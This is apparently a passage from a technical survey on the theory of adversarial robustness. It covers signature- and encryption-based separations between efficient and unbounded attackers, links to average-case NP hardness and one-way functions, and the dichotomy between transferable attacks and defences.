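$$\big(\,[\mathsf{vk}],\ \ \mathsf{LEnc}(b, \mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, b)),\ \ [\,b \oplus \langle u, P \rangle\,],\ \ [u]\,\big)$$

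Square brackets stand for an error-correcting encoding and $\mathsf{LEnc}$ for a list-decodable one. The inner product $\langle u, P \rangle$ is 1 if $u$ and $P$ share a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1101 and 1011 share a 1 in the first and last positions, so their inner product is 0 and the masked bit equals $b$.

A classifier that stores $P$ can compute the inner product and remove the mask. The codes protect $u$ and the masked bit, so even an unbounded attacker cannot prevent this. A learner can also find $P$ efficiently. It can read $b$, $u$ and the masked bit from each untouched example, which gives it one linear equation in the bits of $P$. Somewhat more than $\alpha$ examples are enough to solve for all the bits.

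A classifier that stores much less than $P$ learns almost nothing from the masked bit. Suppose it stores the first half of $P$. It can compute that half's contribution to the inner product, but the other half adds a bit that looks like a fair coin toss, so the sum does too. Other ways of compressing $P$ do no better. A model of $\alpha/2$ bits leaves at least $\alpha/4$ bits of uncertainty about $P$, except with probability $2^{-\alpha/4}$. The inner product is then within $2^{-\alpha/8}$ of a fair coin toss, or $2^{-125}$ when $\alpha = 1{,}000$.

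The small classifier must therefore rely on the signature. If the input simply contained $b$ and its signature, the classifier could detect tampering but not recover $b$, so it would have to refuse. List decoding solves this problem, as in the coding scheme of Micali and colleagues. The classifier outputs the bit from the candidate pair with a valid signature, and an efficient attacker cannot add a valid pair for the opposite bit. As in the 2005 version of that scheme, this works when the attacker changes up to a fraction $1 - \sqrt{R}$ of the codeword's symbols, where $R$ is the code's rate.

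An unbounded attacker forges a signature on $1 - b$, encodes the forged pair, and copies its symbols into a random half of the positions. This fits within the budget because Garg and colleagues choose a rate $R$ below one quarter, which makes $1 - \sqrt{R}$ larger than one half. The signed part is then equally close to the codewords for 0 and for 1, and its distribution is the same whichever label the input had. The masked bit also looks random to a small classifier, so such a classifier can only guess the label.

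In this simplified form, $u$ is as long as $P$, so every input is longer than the model it requires. In the full construction, a short random seed selects about $n$ of the $\alpha$ positions of $P$, and the mask uses only those. The selection method guarantees that if a constant share of $P$ is uncertain, about the same share of the selected part is too. So the inputs can be short even if the model has to be large. In one example from the paper, $n$ is $\lambda^{0.1}$ and $\alpha$ is $\lambda^5$, or $n^{50}$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter.

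The lower bound holds even for learners with unlimited time and data, which Corollary 9 does not cover. But a defender with enough memory can store $P$ and be robust against every attacker, so here computational hardness only reduces the memory that robustness requires. The classifier with no parameters learns nothing from data. Its robustness comes from a decoding program whose author knew exactly how the source constructs its inputs. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in real-world problems.

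Memory can also limit robustness against efficient attackers. Döttling and colleagues consider a defender who does not know during training which distance measure will constrain the attacker. In a simplified version of their task, each input contains three encryptions of the label, each under a different very long key, and the measure determines which one the attacker may alter. A model with room for only one key is safe if the measure is known before training, because it can store the key for an encryption that the attacker cannot alter. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, it can alter the one encryption that the model can decrypt. A model that stores all three keys is safe in either case because it can take a majority vote of the decrypted labels.

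### Every classifier

The strongest separation uses the simplest task. Garg and colleagues present it as a recap of the 2019 construction. Each input consists of an encoded verification key, a random bit and a signature on that bit:

$$\big(\,[\mathsf{vk}],\ b,\ \mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, b)\,\big)$$

The label is $b$. This is Construction 7 applied to a one-pixel image and a classifier that always classifies it correctly, so efficient attackers fail as before.

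An unbounded attacker can do the following:

1. It leaves the encoded key unchanged and searches for all runs of the key generator that produce this verification key.
2. It picks one of these runs at random and takes its signing key.
3. It signs $1 - b$ with that key and replaces the old bit and signature, which takes at most $1 + \ell(n)$ flips.

The altered input has exactly the same distribution as an untouched input with label $1 - b$. No classifier can tell the difference, even with unlimited computing power, unlimited memory and complete knowledge of the task. If a classifier errs on a fraction $\alpha$ of untouched inputs, it gives the answer $1 - b$ on a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the altered ones, and the game counts each of these answers as an error. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged, so

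$$\mathrm{AdvRisk} \;\ge\; \max(\alpha,\, 1 - \alpha) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is the bound for the hard-to-learn task without its negligible term, but it applies to every classifier, however the defender obtained it. Refusing altered inputs does not help, because the classifier must then refuse untouched ones equally often, and those refusals count towards $\alpha$. For the classifier that checks the signature, $\alpha$ is zero, so its adversarial risk is 1 while its computational risk is negligible, which is the largest possible robustness gap.

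### When the attack changes the true label

The attacker in the one-bit task turns a genuine input with label 0 into a genuine input with label 1, and the classifier outputs 1. This counts as an error because the game uses the original label. If the altered input is judged by its own true label instead, the output is correct. The adversarial risk of the classifier that checks signatures then drops from 1 to 0 and the gap disappears, although the task, the classifier and the attacker are unchanged.

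Döttling and colleagues point out that if an attacker may replace an input with a well-formed input of another class, any good classifier has to output the other class, so robust classification is no longer well defined. For example, if an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. This is why the winning conditions give different results on the one-bit task, where a small change alters the true label.

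An unbounded attacker can defeat every classifier only if changes within the attack budget can alter the true labels of many inputs. Let $c$ be the true labelling, and suppose that for all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, no change within the budget alters the value of $c$. The defender could in principle use $c$ itself as the classifier, and its adversarial risk would be at most $\delta$. So if every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one half, the attacker must be able to change the true label of at least half of all inputs.

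The other three tasks each have a classifier that withstands unbounded attackers:

| Task | What an unbounded attacker defeats | What withstands it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied signature | The classifier that accepts one valid copy | A classifier that requires a majority of valid copies |
| Signed version of the hard-to-learn task | Every efficiently learned classifier | A classifier that contains the key $k$ |
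| Label masked with a long string | Every classifier with at most half as many parameters as $P$ has bits | A classifier that stores $P$ |
| Signed bit | Every classifier | Nothing |

Each of the three robust classifiers can also define the true labels for altered inputs. Under these labels, the attacks on the weaker classifiers still cause real errors. In the hard-to-learn task, for example, flipping the first bit changes the weaker classifier's answer but not the pseudorandom value inside the codeword, so the true label stays the same.

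For photographs, people provide the robust labelling. Garg and colleagues (2019) conclude that a theorem can show that every classifier for such a task fails only if it limits the classifier's complexity enough to exclude the human labelling. Degwekar and colleagues likewise describe people as apparently robust and efficient classifiers for natural tasks, with some rate of error. This argument does not give the defender a program that labels images as people do. Every efficiently learnable program, or every program below some size, may still be vulnerable to unbounded attackers.

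The argument also requires a budget too small to change people's answers, and the earlier example with signed images of digits doesn't meet this condition. About 406 flips are enough there to swap one signed image for another, so an unbounded attacker can replace a seven with a three and sign it under the original key. The theorem starts to guarantee a gap only at 522 flips, and at that budget even a person would be marked wrong on such images, because answers are judged by the original label.

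By contrast, the attack in the proof changes only 10 pixels, so a person still sees a seven and the classifier is wrong by either standard. A single Hamming limit counts pixels and signature bits alike, so an attacker can use the changes allowed for the signature on the image instead. Separate limits of 10 pixels and 512 signature bits would rule out the swap but still allow the attack in the proof. An efficient attacker would still fail under these limits, and an unbounded one would still defeat the original classifier, but a person who ignored the signature would read the digit correctly.

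## Why the separation needs hard computational problems

Every separation above assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which nobody has proved. A better construction cannot remove the need for such assumptions, because an unconditional proof that efficient attackers with a classifier's code do noticeably worse than unbounded ones would also show that P differs from NP, a famous open conjecture. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

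An adversarial example is easy to check by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier. If P equalled NP, it would also be easy to find. An attacker could efficiently determine whether any adversarial example for $x$ begins with a 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and repeat this for the remaining bits, finding the whole example after about $n$ steps. Efficient attackers would then succeed whenever unbounded ones do, so there would be no robustness gap.

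Garg and colleagues prove in their Theorem 18 that a gap between robustness to bounded and unbounded attackers requires NP problems that are hard on average. This is a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP, which guarantees only that some NP problems are hard in the worst case. Those hard instances could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one, and the security game draws its challenges at random.

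### From a robustness gap to a formula

The theorem has five conditions:

1. Efficient attackers with budget $b$ win against the learner $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$, plus a negligible term.
2. Unbounded attackers with the same budget win with probability at least $\beta$.
3. The difference $\varepsilon = \beta - \alpha$ is at least $1/n^c$ for some fixed $c$.
4. An efficient algorithm can sample from the distribution $D$.
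5. An efficient algorithm can check whether two inputs are within distance $b$ of each other.

The proof also runs $L$, so $L$ must take polynomial time.

The conclusion is that a hard sampler for NP exists. This is an efficient algorithm that outputs Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Except with negligible probability, each formula is satisfiable, meaning some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. Yet every polynomial-size circuit has only a negligible chance of finding such an assignment.

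A first version of the sampler runs the challenger's part of the security game to get a classifier $h$ and a fresh example $(x, y)$. It then writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some $x'$ has $d(x, x') \le b$ and $h(x') \neq y$.

This step uses the Cook–Levin theorem, which turns any efficient check into a formula of polynomial size. Each intermediate value of the computation gets its own variable, and each operation adds a condition. For example, an operation that computes $c$ as "$a$ and $b$" adds the condition that $c$ is true exactly when both $a$ and $b$ are true.

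Suppose $h$ outputs the majority of three bits and the attacker can flip at most one bit. For $x = 110$ with label 1, the formula has two solutions, 100 and 010. For $x = 111$ it has none, because every string within one flip of it still has a majority of ones. Of the eight possible inputs, only 000 and 111 give unsatisfiable formulas, so the adversarial risk on uniformly random inputs is 75 percent.

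If the classifier can refuse, the formula must also require that $h$ does not refuse $x'$ when $x'$ differs from $x$. The printed proof omits this condition. Without it, an attacker against the signature construction could satisfy the formula by flipping one bit of the signature, which causes a refusal rather than a wrong label.

The formula is satisfiable exactly when an adversarial example exists, so it is satisfiable with probability at least $\beta$. An efficient algorithm that solved it with probability noticeably above $\alpha$ would be an attacker that the first condition rules out.

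### Why the attacker must see the classifier

The formula contains the classifier's code, so an algorithm that solves it corresponds to an attacker with white-box access. In the default game, the attacker can only query the classifier, and a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can then exist even if no computational problem is hard.

Suppose each input consists of $2n + 1$ copies of the label followed by $n$ random bits, and the budget is $n$ flips. The learner stores the random part $r$ of its first training example. Its classifier outputs the majority of the copies, but gives the opposite answer whenever the random part equals $r$. Every input has an adversarial example within $n$ flips. Each query has only a $2^{-n}$ chance of guessing $r$, so an attacker limited to polynomially many queries almost never finds an adversarial example, however much it computes between queries.

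Anyone who has this classifier's code can read $r$ directly from it, so Theorem 18 is correct only if condition 1 covers white-box attackers. The signature constructions meet this stricter condition because their classifiers contain no secrets.

### Making the formulas reliably hard

The first sampler's formulas are hard only in a weak sense. For the signed digit classifier described earlier, $\beta$ is 90 percent, so up to a tenth of the formulas may have no solution, and $\alpha$ is 2 percent, so an efficient algorithm may solve one in fifty. Requiring solutions to 20 formulas at once would make the solver's task much harder, but the chance that all 20 have solutions could be as low as 12 percent.

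Garg and colleagues therefore begin by requiring solutions to only some of the formulas. They draw $k = n/\varepsilon^2$ formulas and combine them into one that is satisfiable when at least a fraction

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

of them are. The number of satisfiable formulas rarely falls far below its average, so the combined formula is satisfiable except with probability at most $e^{-n/4}$. With the digit classifier and $n = 100$, the batch has about 130 formulas. On average at least 117 have solutions, and 60 are enough.

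Suppose an efficient solver succeeds on such batches with probability $p$. To use it on a single new formula, place that formula at a random position among $k - 1$ freshly drawn ones and run the solver on the batch. When the solver succeeds, it solves at least a fraction $\tau$ of the positions, and nothing distinguishes the new formula from the others. It therefore solves the new formula with probability at least $p\tau$. Since this cannot noticeably exceed $\alpha$,

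$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

up to a negligible term. In the example, $p$ is at most about 4.3 percent. Garg and colleagues use the looser bound $1 - \varepsilon/3$, which is enough for the last step.

The final sampler draws on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ batches, all satisfiable except with negligible probability, and requires a solution to each. If a solver's successes on different batches were independent, its chance of solving 20 batches in the example would be about $10^{-27}$. A real solver receives all the batches together, so its successes may be correlated. Garg and colleagues use a known result about repeated puzzles, whose proof technique goes back to Yao in 1982, to show that its chance of solving them all is still negligible.

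### Hard problems without their solutions

Anyone can use a one-way function $f$ to create a hard problem together with its solution, by choosing a random $r$ as the solution and publishing $f(r)$ as the problem. The sampler in Theorem 18 creates a hard problem without producing its solution. It trains a classifier, draws an input and writes down the conditions an adversarial example would have to satisfy, but it never finds such an example.

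Cryptography usually needs hard problems together with their solutions. A signer, for example, must hold a key that a forger cannot find. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019) explain in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* that being able to sample hard problems with their solutions is equivalent to having a one-way function. Given such a sampler, let $f$ map the sampler's random choices to the problem it outputs. Anyone who could invert $f$ could find random choices that produce a given problem, rerun the sampler with them and read off a solution.

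The same argument applies to classifiers. If a defender can efficiently sample challenges together with adversarial examples for them, and succeeds noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, then one-way functions exist. In the signature construction, the source can do this when misclassified images are easy to find, because it holds the signing key while it creates the input.

The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo illustrated the difference between average-case hardness and one-way functions with a story that Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) retell in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*. A schoolteacher, humiliated when the young Gauss solves his exercise, becomes obsessed with finding problems that Gauss cannot solve. If NP is hard on average, the teacher can find them. If one-way functions exist, he can also show the class the answers. Impagliazzo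 called a world where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist Pessiland, and nobody has ruled out that we live in it.

### Does a gap also give one-way functions?

Garg and colleagues leave open whether their theorem could be strengthened to yield one-way functions. For arbitrary classifiers, proving such a stronger theorem is as hard as solving a central problem in cryptography, because any hard sampler can be turned into a classifier with a robustness gap.

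Suppose the sampler's formulas have 300 variables. Each input contains a formula encoded with an error-correcting code that tolerates 300 bit flips, 601 copies of a random label, and a slot of 300 zeros. The classifier outputs the majority of the copies, unless the slot contains a satisfying assignment for the formula, in which case it outputs the opposite label. An attacker who can flip up to 300 bits cannot change the decoded formula or the majority, so it has to write a satisfying assignment into the slot. An unbounded attacker can almost always do this, but an efficient one has a negligible chance, even with the classifier's source code.

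This classifier would be robust if it ignored the slot, but Theorem 18 still applies to it. A white-box robustness gap for some classifier therefore exists exactly when a hard sampler exists. If every such gap implied that one-way functions exist, average-case hardness of NP would imply it too, and Pessiland would be impossible. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam call the question of whether average-case hardness of NP implies one-way functions arguably the most important open problem in the foundations of cryptography. Deriving one-way functions from P ≠ NP alone would be at least as difficult, and the survey *Average-Case Complexity* lists that as a long-standing open question.

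Pass and Venkitasubramaniam partly answer this by showing that if NP is hard on average, then either one-way functions exist or some total search problem is hard on average. A total search problem is one where every instance has a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A robustness gap therefore implies one of these two kinds of hardness, provided the starting problem is hard at all large input lengths, though the resulting problem may be hard only at infinitely many.

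The proof uses puzzles with several rounds of messages, which an unbounded player almost always wins and an efficient player almost never does. It adds a round so that the unbounded player can always win, then merges two rounds into one. Merging rounds can make a puzzle easy, but the proof shows that this happens only if one-way functions exist. If they don't exist, the merged puzzle is a hard total search problem.

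They know of only two ways to reach one-way functions, and both need an extra assumption. Ostrovsky and Wigderson assume that every NP problem has zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a solution exists without revealing it. Komargodski and colleagues assume a strong form of program obfuscation and then need only worst-case hardness.

There is also evidence that standard proof methods cannot settle the question. *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?* describes an artificial setting in which every algorithm has access to a special oracle, a certain search problem is hard on average, and one-way functions do not exist. A proof that derived one-way functions from the hard problem, using it only as a black box, would also work in that setting, so no such proof can succeed. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) makes progress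 on the conjecture that black-box methods also cannot turn one-way functions into hard total search problems. If the conjecture is right, black-box methods cannot show that either alternative in Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's theorem implies the other.

### When learning is the hard part

Degwekar and colleagues prove a similar theorem about the learner and do obtain one-way functions. They consider two classes of inputs with distributions $D_0$ and $D_1$ and make two assumptions:

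- A robust classifier exists. For at least 90 percent of the inputs in each class, it gives the correct label to everything within distance $d$. It may take unlimited computing power.
- One efficient attacker $P$, who changes inputs by at most $d$, defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Each of them labels at most 60 percent of the altered inputs correctly.

The proof also requires efficient sampling from both classes. It compares the distribution of the altered input $P(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from $D_0$ with its distribution when $x$ is drawn from $D_1$.

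These distributions are statistically far apart, because the robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90 percent of altered inputs from $D_1$ and at most 10 percent of those from $D_0$, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart well. The second assumption rules out efficient classifiers with more than 60 percent accuracy, which corresponds to a difference of only 20 points when the classes are equally likely.

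To get a one-way function from two such distributions, let $f$ take a class $b$ and random choices $r$, use $r$ to draw an input from $D_b$, and output that input as altered by $P$. If someone could efficiently sample a random preimage of any output, the class in that preimage would usually be correct, because few altered inputs are about equally likely under both classes. The resulting difference would be at least $0.8^2$, or 64 points, far above the permitted 20. So sampling random preimages of $f$ is infeasible, and a standard conversion turns such a function into an ordinary one-way function.

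In the hard-to-learn task described earlier, for example, $P$ overwrites the visible label bit, and only someone with the key can tell the class from what remains.

This argument yields one-way functions because the solution to the hard problem is known when the problem is generated. The problem is to find an input's label, and the source generates the label before the input. In Theorem 18, the problem is to find an adversarial example, and no such example is generated in advance.

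### A weak form of public-key encryption

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Degwekar and colleagues observe that some classification tasks work the same way. To encrypt a bit $b$, the sender draws an input from $D_b$ and applies $P$ to it. The recipient decrypts the result with the robust classifier, which must now be efficient.

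Two further conditions are necessary. The sender must be able to generate fresh inputs from both classes, which the hard-to-learn task based on pseudorandom functions does not allow. Someone must also be able to create the task and its robust classifier together, which may be impossible if the task occurs naturally.

One of their own tasks, with inputs of $8n$ bits, meets both conditions. Inputs in class 0 satisfy a public list of $2n$ linear equations, each of which says that certain bits contain an even number of ones. Flipping every bit of such an input gives an input in class 1. Anyone can classify an unaltered input by checking the equations. But after $P$ flips about $\sqrt{n}/3$ random bits, no efficient algorithm can tell the two classes apart if the standard problem of learning parity with noise is hard.

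The designer, however, has hidden $n$ sparse equations among the combinations of the public ones. Each sparse equation involves an odd number of bits, about $\sqrt{n}/3$, and each bit appears in at most that many of them. An attacker who flips $\sqrt{n}$ bits can therefore change the outcome of at most a third of the sparse equations. At least two thirds still hold for class 0, and at least two thirds fail for class 1. The sparse equations serve as the private key, and the security proof of Alekhnovich's encryption scheme also proves that no efficient learner finds a robust classifier.

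### One attacker for every classifier

Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about $P$ is strong. The attacker must be constructive, meaning that it finds the altered inputs efficiently, and universal, meaning that the same attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier without looking at any of them. Gradient attacks on image classifiers are constructive but not universal, because they compute each change from the network under attack. Their success therefore does not show that a task meets the assumption.

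A weaker assumption would let the attacker query the classifier before it alters the input. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether this assumption implies that one-way functions exist. They show that for every time limit $T$, some attacker can defeat all classifiers that run within $T$, without querying them. But this attacker may need polynomially more time than $T$. The function $f$ runs the attacker, so computing $f$ could take more time than is allowed to the algorithms it is supposed to resist. A one-way function must be fast to compute and hard to invert even for algorithms with far more time.

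### If a task seems to contain no cryptography

Theorem 18 shows that if a classifier has a white-box robustness gap, the formulas built from it must be hard to solve. It does not require those formulas to contain anything like a signature or a key. Even in Pessiland, where secure signatures do not exist, the classifier with the empty slot would have a gap.

To rule out a gap, someone has to show that these particular formulas are easy, usually by giving an attack. For the simple MNIST classifier described earlier, the one-step gradient method is such an attack. Seeing no reason for a problem to be hard does not show that it is easy. Most researchers believe that NP is hard on average, but this protects a particular classifier only if a reduction connects finding its adversarial examples to a hard problem.

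Suppose a robust classifier exists, both classes are easy to sample, and the task yields no one-way function. The theorem of Degwekar and colleagues then implies that no universal attacker exists, so for every efficient attacker, some efficient learner produces a classifier that labels more than 60 percent of that attacker's inputs correctly. This is much weaker than learning a robust classifier, because each attacker may require a different learner, and a classifier that withstands one attacker may fail against another. Degwekar and colleagues suggest that for natural tasks, an efficient robust learner exists and nobody has found it yet, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

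Showing that robust learning is feasible requires an algorithm. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives one for Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions. The benchmark is the most accurate classifier for which a random input lies within distance $r$ of the decision boundary with probability at most $Kr$, for every $r$. The algorithm learns a classifier whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the benchmark's. For a chosen $r$, a random input lies within distance $r$ of the learned classifier's boundary with probability $O(Kr)$.

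A natural approach is to fit a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much it varies within distance $r$ of each input, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues instead add an extra coordinate to the polynomial, which gives upper and lower bounds on the variation. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time is at most about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^4}$, so it is polynomial in $d$ when $K$ and $\varepsilon$ are fixed. $K$ is constant for balls, but for general convex sets the bound on $K$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, so the exponent grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

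## Tasks that have either a universal attack or a defence

Most of the theorems so far treat all polynomial running times alike. A defender who takes $n^2$ steps and an attacker who takes $n^{10}$ both count as efficient, although for $n = 1{,}000$ the attacker does $10^{24}$ times as much work. Another line of research sets an explicit limit on the size of the circuit each side can use, and asks how large an advantage one side needs to be sure of winning. A circuit's size is its number of logic gates, which roughly corresponds to the number of steps a program takes.

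### Who moves first and who must win

The attacker in this game may submit any input, whereas in the game of Garg and colleagues it has to stay close to a natural one. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender labels each one and may also flag it as suspicious. A wrong label counts as an error even if the input is flagged. Flags help only if the defender flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones, so a defender who flags everything gains nothing.

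Suppose an attacker sends 100 messages and causes a spam filter to mislabel 40 of them. The filter flags 4 of the 100, only one more than the 3 it flags in every 100 natural messages.

Gluch and colleagues define three ways for one side to win:

| | Order of moves | Who must win |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable attack | The attacker sends its inputs without seeing any model. The defender then computes labels and flags. | One attacker, against every defender within a size limit |
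| Adversarial defence | The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule. The attacker studies both and sends its inputs, which the published model labels. | One defender, against every attacker within a size limit |
| Active defence | The defender publishes a model and a rule, and the attacker replies. The defender then does further computation before it answers. | One defender, against every attacker within a size limit |

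A transferable attack must satisfy two conditions against every defender within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error rate}] \ge c, \qquad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{flag rate on the attack}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{flag rate on natural inputs}]\,\big| < s$$

An attack can easily meet either condition alone. It can fool every defender with strange inputs that no small circuit can label, but these are easy to tell apart from natural inputs. It can also avoid standing out by using natural inputs, but defenders label those correctly.

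Both kinds of defence must be accurate on natural inputs. Against each attacker, they must also either keep the error rate below a threshold or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate.

A task without a transferable attack does not automatically have a defence. Every attack on such a task fails against some defender, but different attacks may fail against different defenders. Similarly, every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to another move, but no move beats all the others.

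### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proved that every learnable classification task has an adversarial defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. A watermark lets the person who trained a model prove that someone else has copied it. The owner prepares queries that look natural but that a thief with less compute than the owner will answer wrongly, even with a copy of the model. Someone who trains a model from scratch with as much compute as the owner can answer them correctly, so independent developers can be told apart from thieves.

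The paper derives a rule of thumb from this result. Against an attacker with a computational budget of $T$, a defender who uses about $T^2$ computation can build a defence whenever one exists. For example, a thousand chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second would use up an attacker's budget of $10^{20}$ operations in 100 seconds, but the same chips would need about 300 trillion years to perform the defender's $10^{40}$ operations.

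Głuch and colleagues add that if a procedure with budget $T^2$ fails, this is evidence that the task has a transferable attack. The evidence is weak because the theorem guarantees only that some circuit of that size would succeed, so a different procedure might have worked.

### From three alternatives to two

In the later paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss observe that a watermark already provides a transferable attack. The owner can send the watermark queries to defenders who have never seen the model, and these defenders can do no better than a thief who has it. The three alternatives therefore reduce to two. The guarantees that follow from the 2024 proof are poor, so Gluch and colleagues prove a stronger version directly.

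Let $S$ be a budget, and suppose that circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$, up to a logarithmic factor, can learn the task. Then at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size $O(S)$, meaning at most a constant times $S$, that beats every defender of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$
- an adversarial defence of size $O(S)$ that withstands every attacker of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$

The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. If the learner's error rate and its chance of failure are both 1 percent, the attack makes every small defender err on at least 10 percent of inputs, and the flag rates differ by less than one percentage point. The 2024 argument allows the flag rates to differ by up to 80 percentage points for an attack of the same strength.

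Either the defence keeps the error rate below 25 percent, compared with 44 percent from the older argument, or its flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender might need hundreds of millions of inputs to notice a difference that small, so the result does not guarantee a detector that can recognise an individual attack.

### The proof as a two-player game

The proof uses a table with a row for every attacker of size about $\sqrt{S}$ and a column for every defender of the same size. Each entry is a weighted sum of the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly and the defender's success at telling that input from a natural one. The attacker picks a row to make the entry small, while the defender picks a column to make it large.

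By von Neumann's min-max theorem, such a game has a value that each side can secure on average by choosing randomly among its options with suitable probabilities, even if the opponent knows those probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move with probability one third cannot lose on average.

The best random strategy might mix so many circuits that no attacker or defender could implement it. Lipton, who proposed the polynomial-time channel, proved with Young in 1994 that a small mixture is nearly as good. If the opponent has $N$ options, an equal mixture of

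$$k = \frac{\ln N}{2\gamma^2}$$

circuits comes within a fraction $\gamma$ of the payoff range of the best result. With $2^{1000}$ options and $\gamma = 0.1$, about 35,000 circuits are enough.

There are roughly $2^{s \log s}$ circuits of size $s$, so the mixture needs about $s \log s$ of them. Each has size $s$, so the mixture's total size is about $s^2 \log s$. The winning side therefore needs about the square of its opponents' budget.

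If the value of the game is low, the mixture of attackers is a transferable attack. If it is high, the mixture of defenders does well against every small attacker, and the defender builds its defence from it in three steps:

1. It runs the ordinary learning algorithm and publishes the resulting classifier $f$.
2. It tosses a coin in private. On heads, it flags the inputs that the mixture flags.
3. On tails, it flags the inputs on which the mixture's label differs from the label $f$ gives.

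If an attacker fools $f$ but not the mixture, the two disagree and the flag rate rises. To fool both, the attacker must send inputs that the mixture can distinguish from natural ones. Seeing $f$ does not help a small attacker, because it could have trained a similar classifier itself, and the table already includes attackers that do so.

Gluch and colleagues consider the result good news because a defender either has a defence or knows that looking for one is pointless, but in practice the defender does not learn which case applies. The table has exponentially many rows and columns, and the proof gives no feasible way to compute the game's value or find the winning mixture. The proof also treats each input length separately, so the theorem guarantees only that one of the two alternatives works for about half of all lengths.

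### A task where every defender fails

Głuch and colleagues built a task with a transferable attack from fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The later paper needs only public-key encryption. All inputs contain the same public key $\mathsf{pk}$, and nobody in the game has the private key. A natural input consists of the key, a random bit $y$ and an encryption of $y$:

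$$\big(\,\mathsf{pk},\ y,\ \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, y)\,\big)$$

The true label of any input that carries this key is the encrypted bit. The task is trivial to learn because a classifier can read the visible bit on natural inputs.

The attacker encrypts a random bit $y$ but shows an independent random bit $y'$ in its place. The visible bit gives no information about the label, so any efficient defender is wrong about half the time. A defender who could tell these inputs from natural ones could also tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which would break the encryption scheme.

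Half of the attacker's inputs are natural inputs, and the rest differ from a natural input by one flipped bit. The flips must be random, because if the attacker always flipped the visible bit, a defender could give the opposite answer and always be right.

The same method works for any task. Gluch and colleagues attach a public key and an encryption of 0 to each natural input, and define the true label of any input as its original label, reversed if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, but an attacker can encrypt a random bit to make the label unpredictable. The added ciphertext exposes an arbitrary task to a universal attack, whereas the signature that Garg and colleagues added to inputs protected an arbitrary classifier. Neither construction shows whether the original task has a universal attack or a defence.

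Some simple tasks have a defence against all attackers, including unbounded ones. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999, and the label is 1 for every number at or above an unknown threshold. In the training data, the largest number with label 0 is 480 and the smallest with label 1 is 510. The defender publishes a classifier that outputs 1 from 481 upwards and flags the numbers from 481 to 509. The classifier can be wrong only on these 29 numbers, so it flags every error an attacker can cause. It flags a random natural input 2.9 percent of the time.

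Głuch and colleagues extend this kind of defence to every task with a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that can be given every combination of labels by the possible labellings. For thresholds it is 1. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic primitive. This result resembles the earlier theorem of Degwekar and colleagues about tasks that are hard to learn robustly.

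### Tasks with many valid answers

The defence in the proof treats disagreement between two labels as a sign of error. This is sound in classification, where only one label is right. In a generative task, such as writing a summary, two different answers can both be valid, and a defender who has only examples may not be able to check either.

Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side's advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. The task is based on a long computation that extra processors cannot speed up much. An input at level $\ell$ contains the computation's state after $\ell$ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state from at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, also with a proof. For an input at level 1,000,000, any state from step 1,001,000 onwards is valid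 if it comes with a proof.

Half of natural inputs are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and only about one in a million is above level 20. Half of the inputs arrive encrypted so that the defender can compute on them but can't see their level.

Suppose the defender can afford a million steps of training. It can store some of the states it reaches and publish a model that answers with them. The attacker then defeats the model as follows:

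1. It starts from a low-level input and asks the model for an answer.
2. It submits that answer as the next input, and repeats this. Each valid answer raises the level by at least $\sqrt{\ell}$, so about 2,000 rounds would take it past level 1,000,000.
3. The model cannot keep producing states that nobody had the resources to compute, so at some level it starts to fail.
4. The attacker encrypts the input at which the model failed. It sends this input half of the time and an ordinary unencrypted input otherwise.

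The encryption hides the unusual level, and the model errs on about a quarter or more of the attacker's inputs. The defender could have built a stronger model for those inputs, so the attacker must test the model on encrypted inputs and read the answers to find the failure. The task therefore uses identity-based encryption, which has a separate key for each name, and the attacker can collect the keys for some names from natural inputs.

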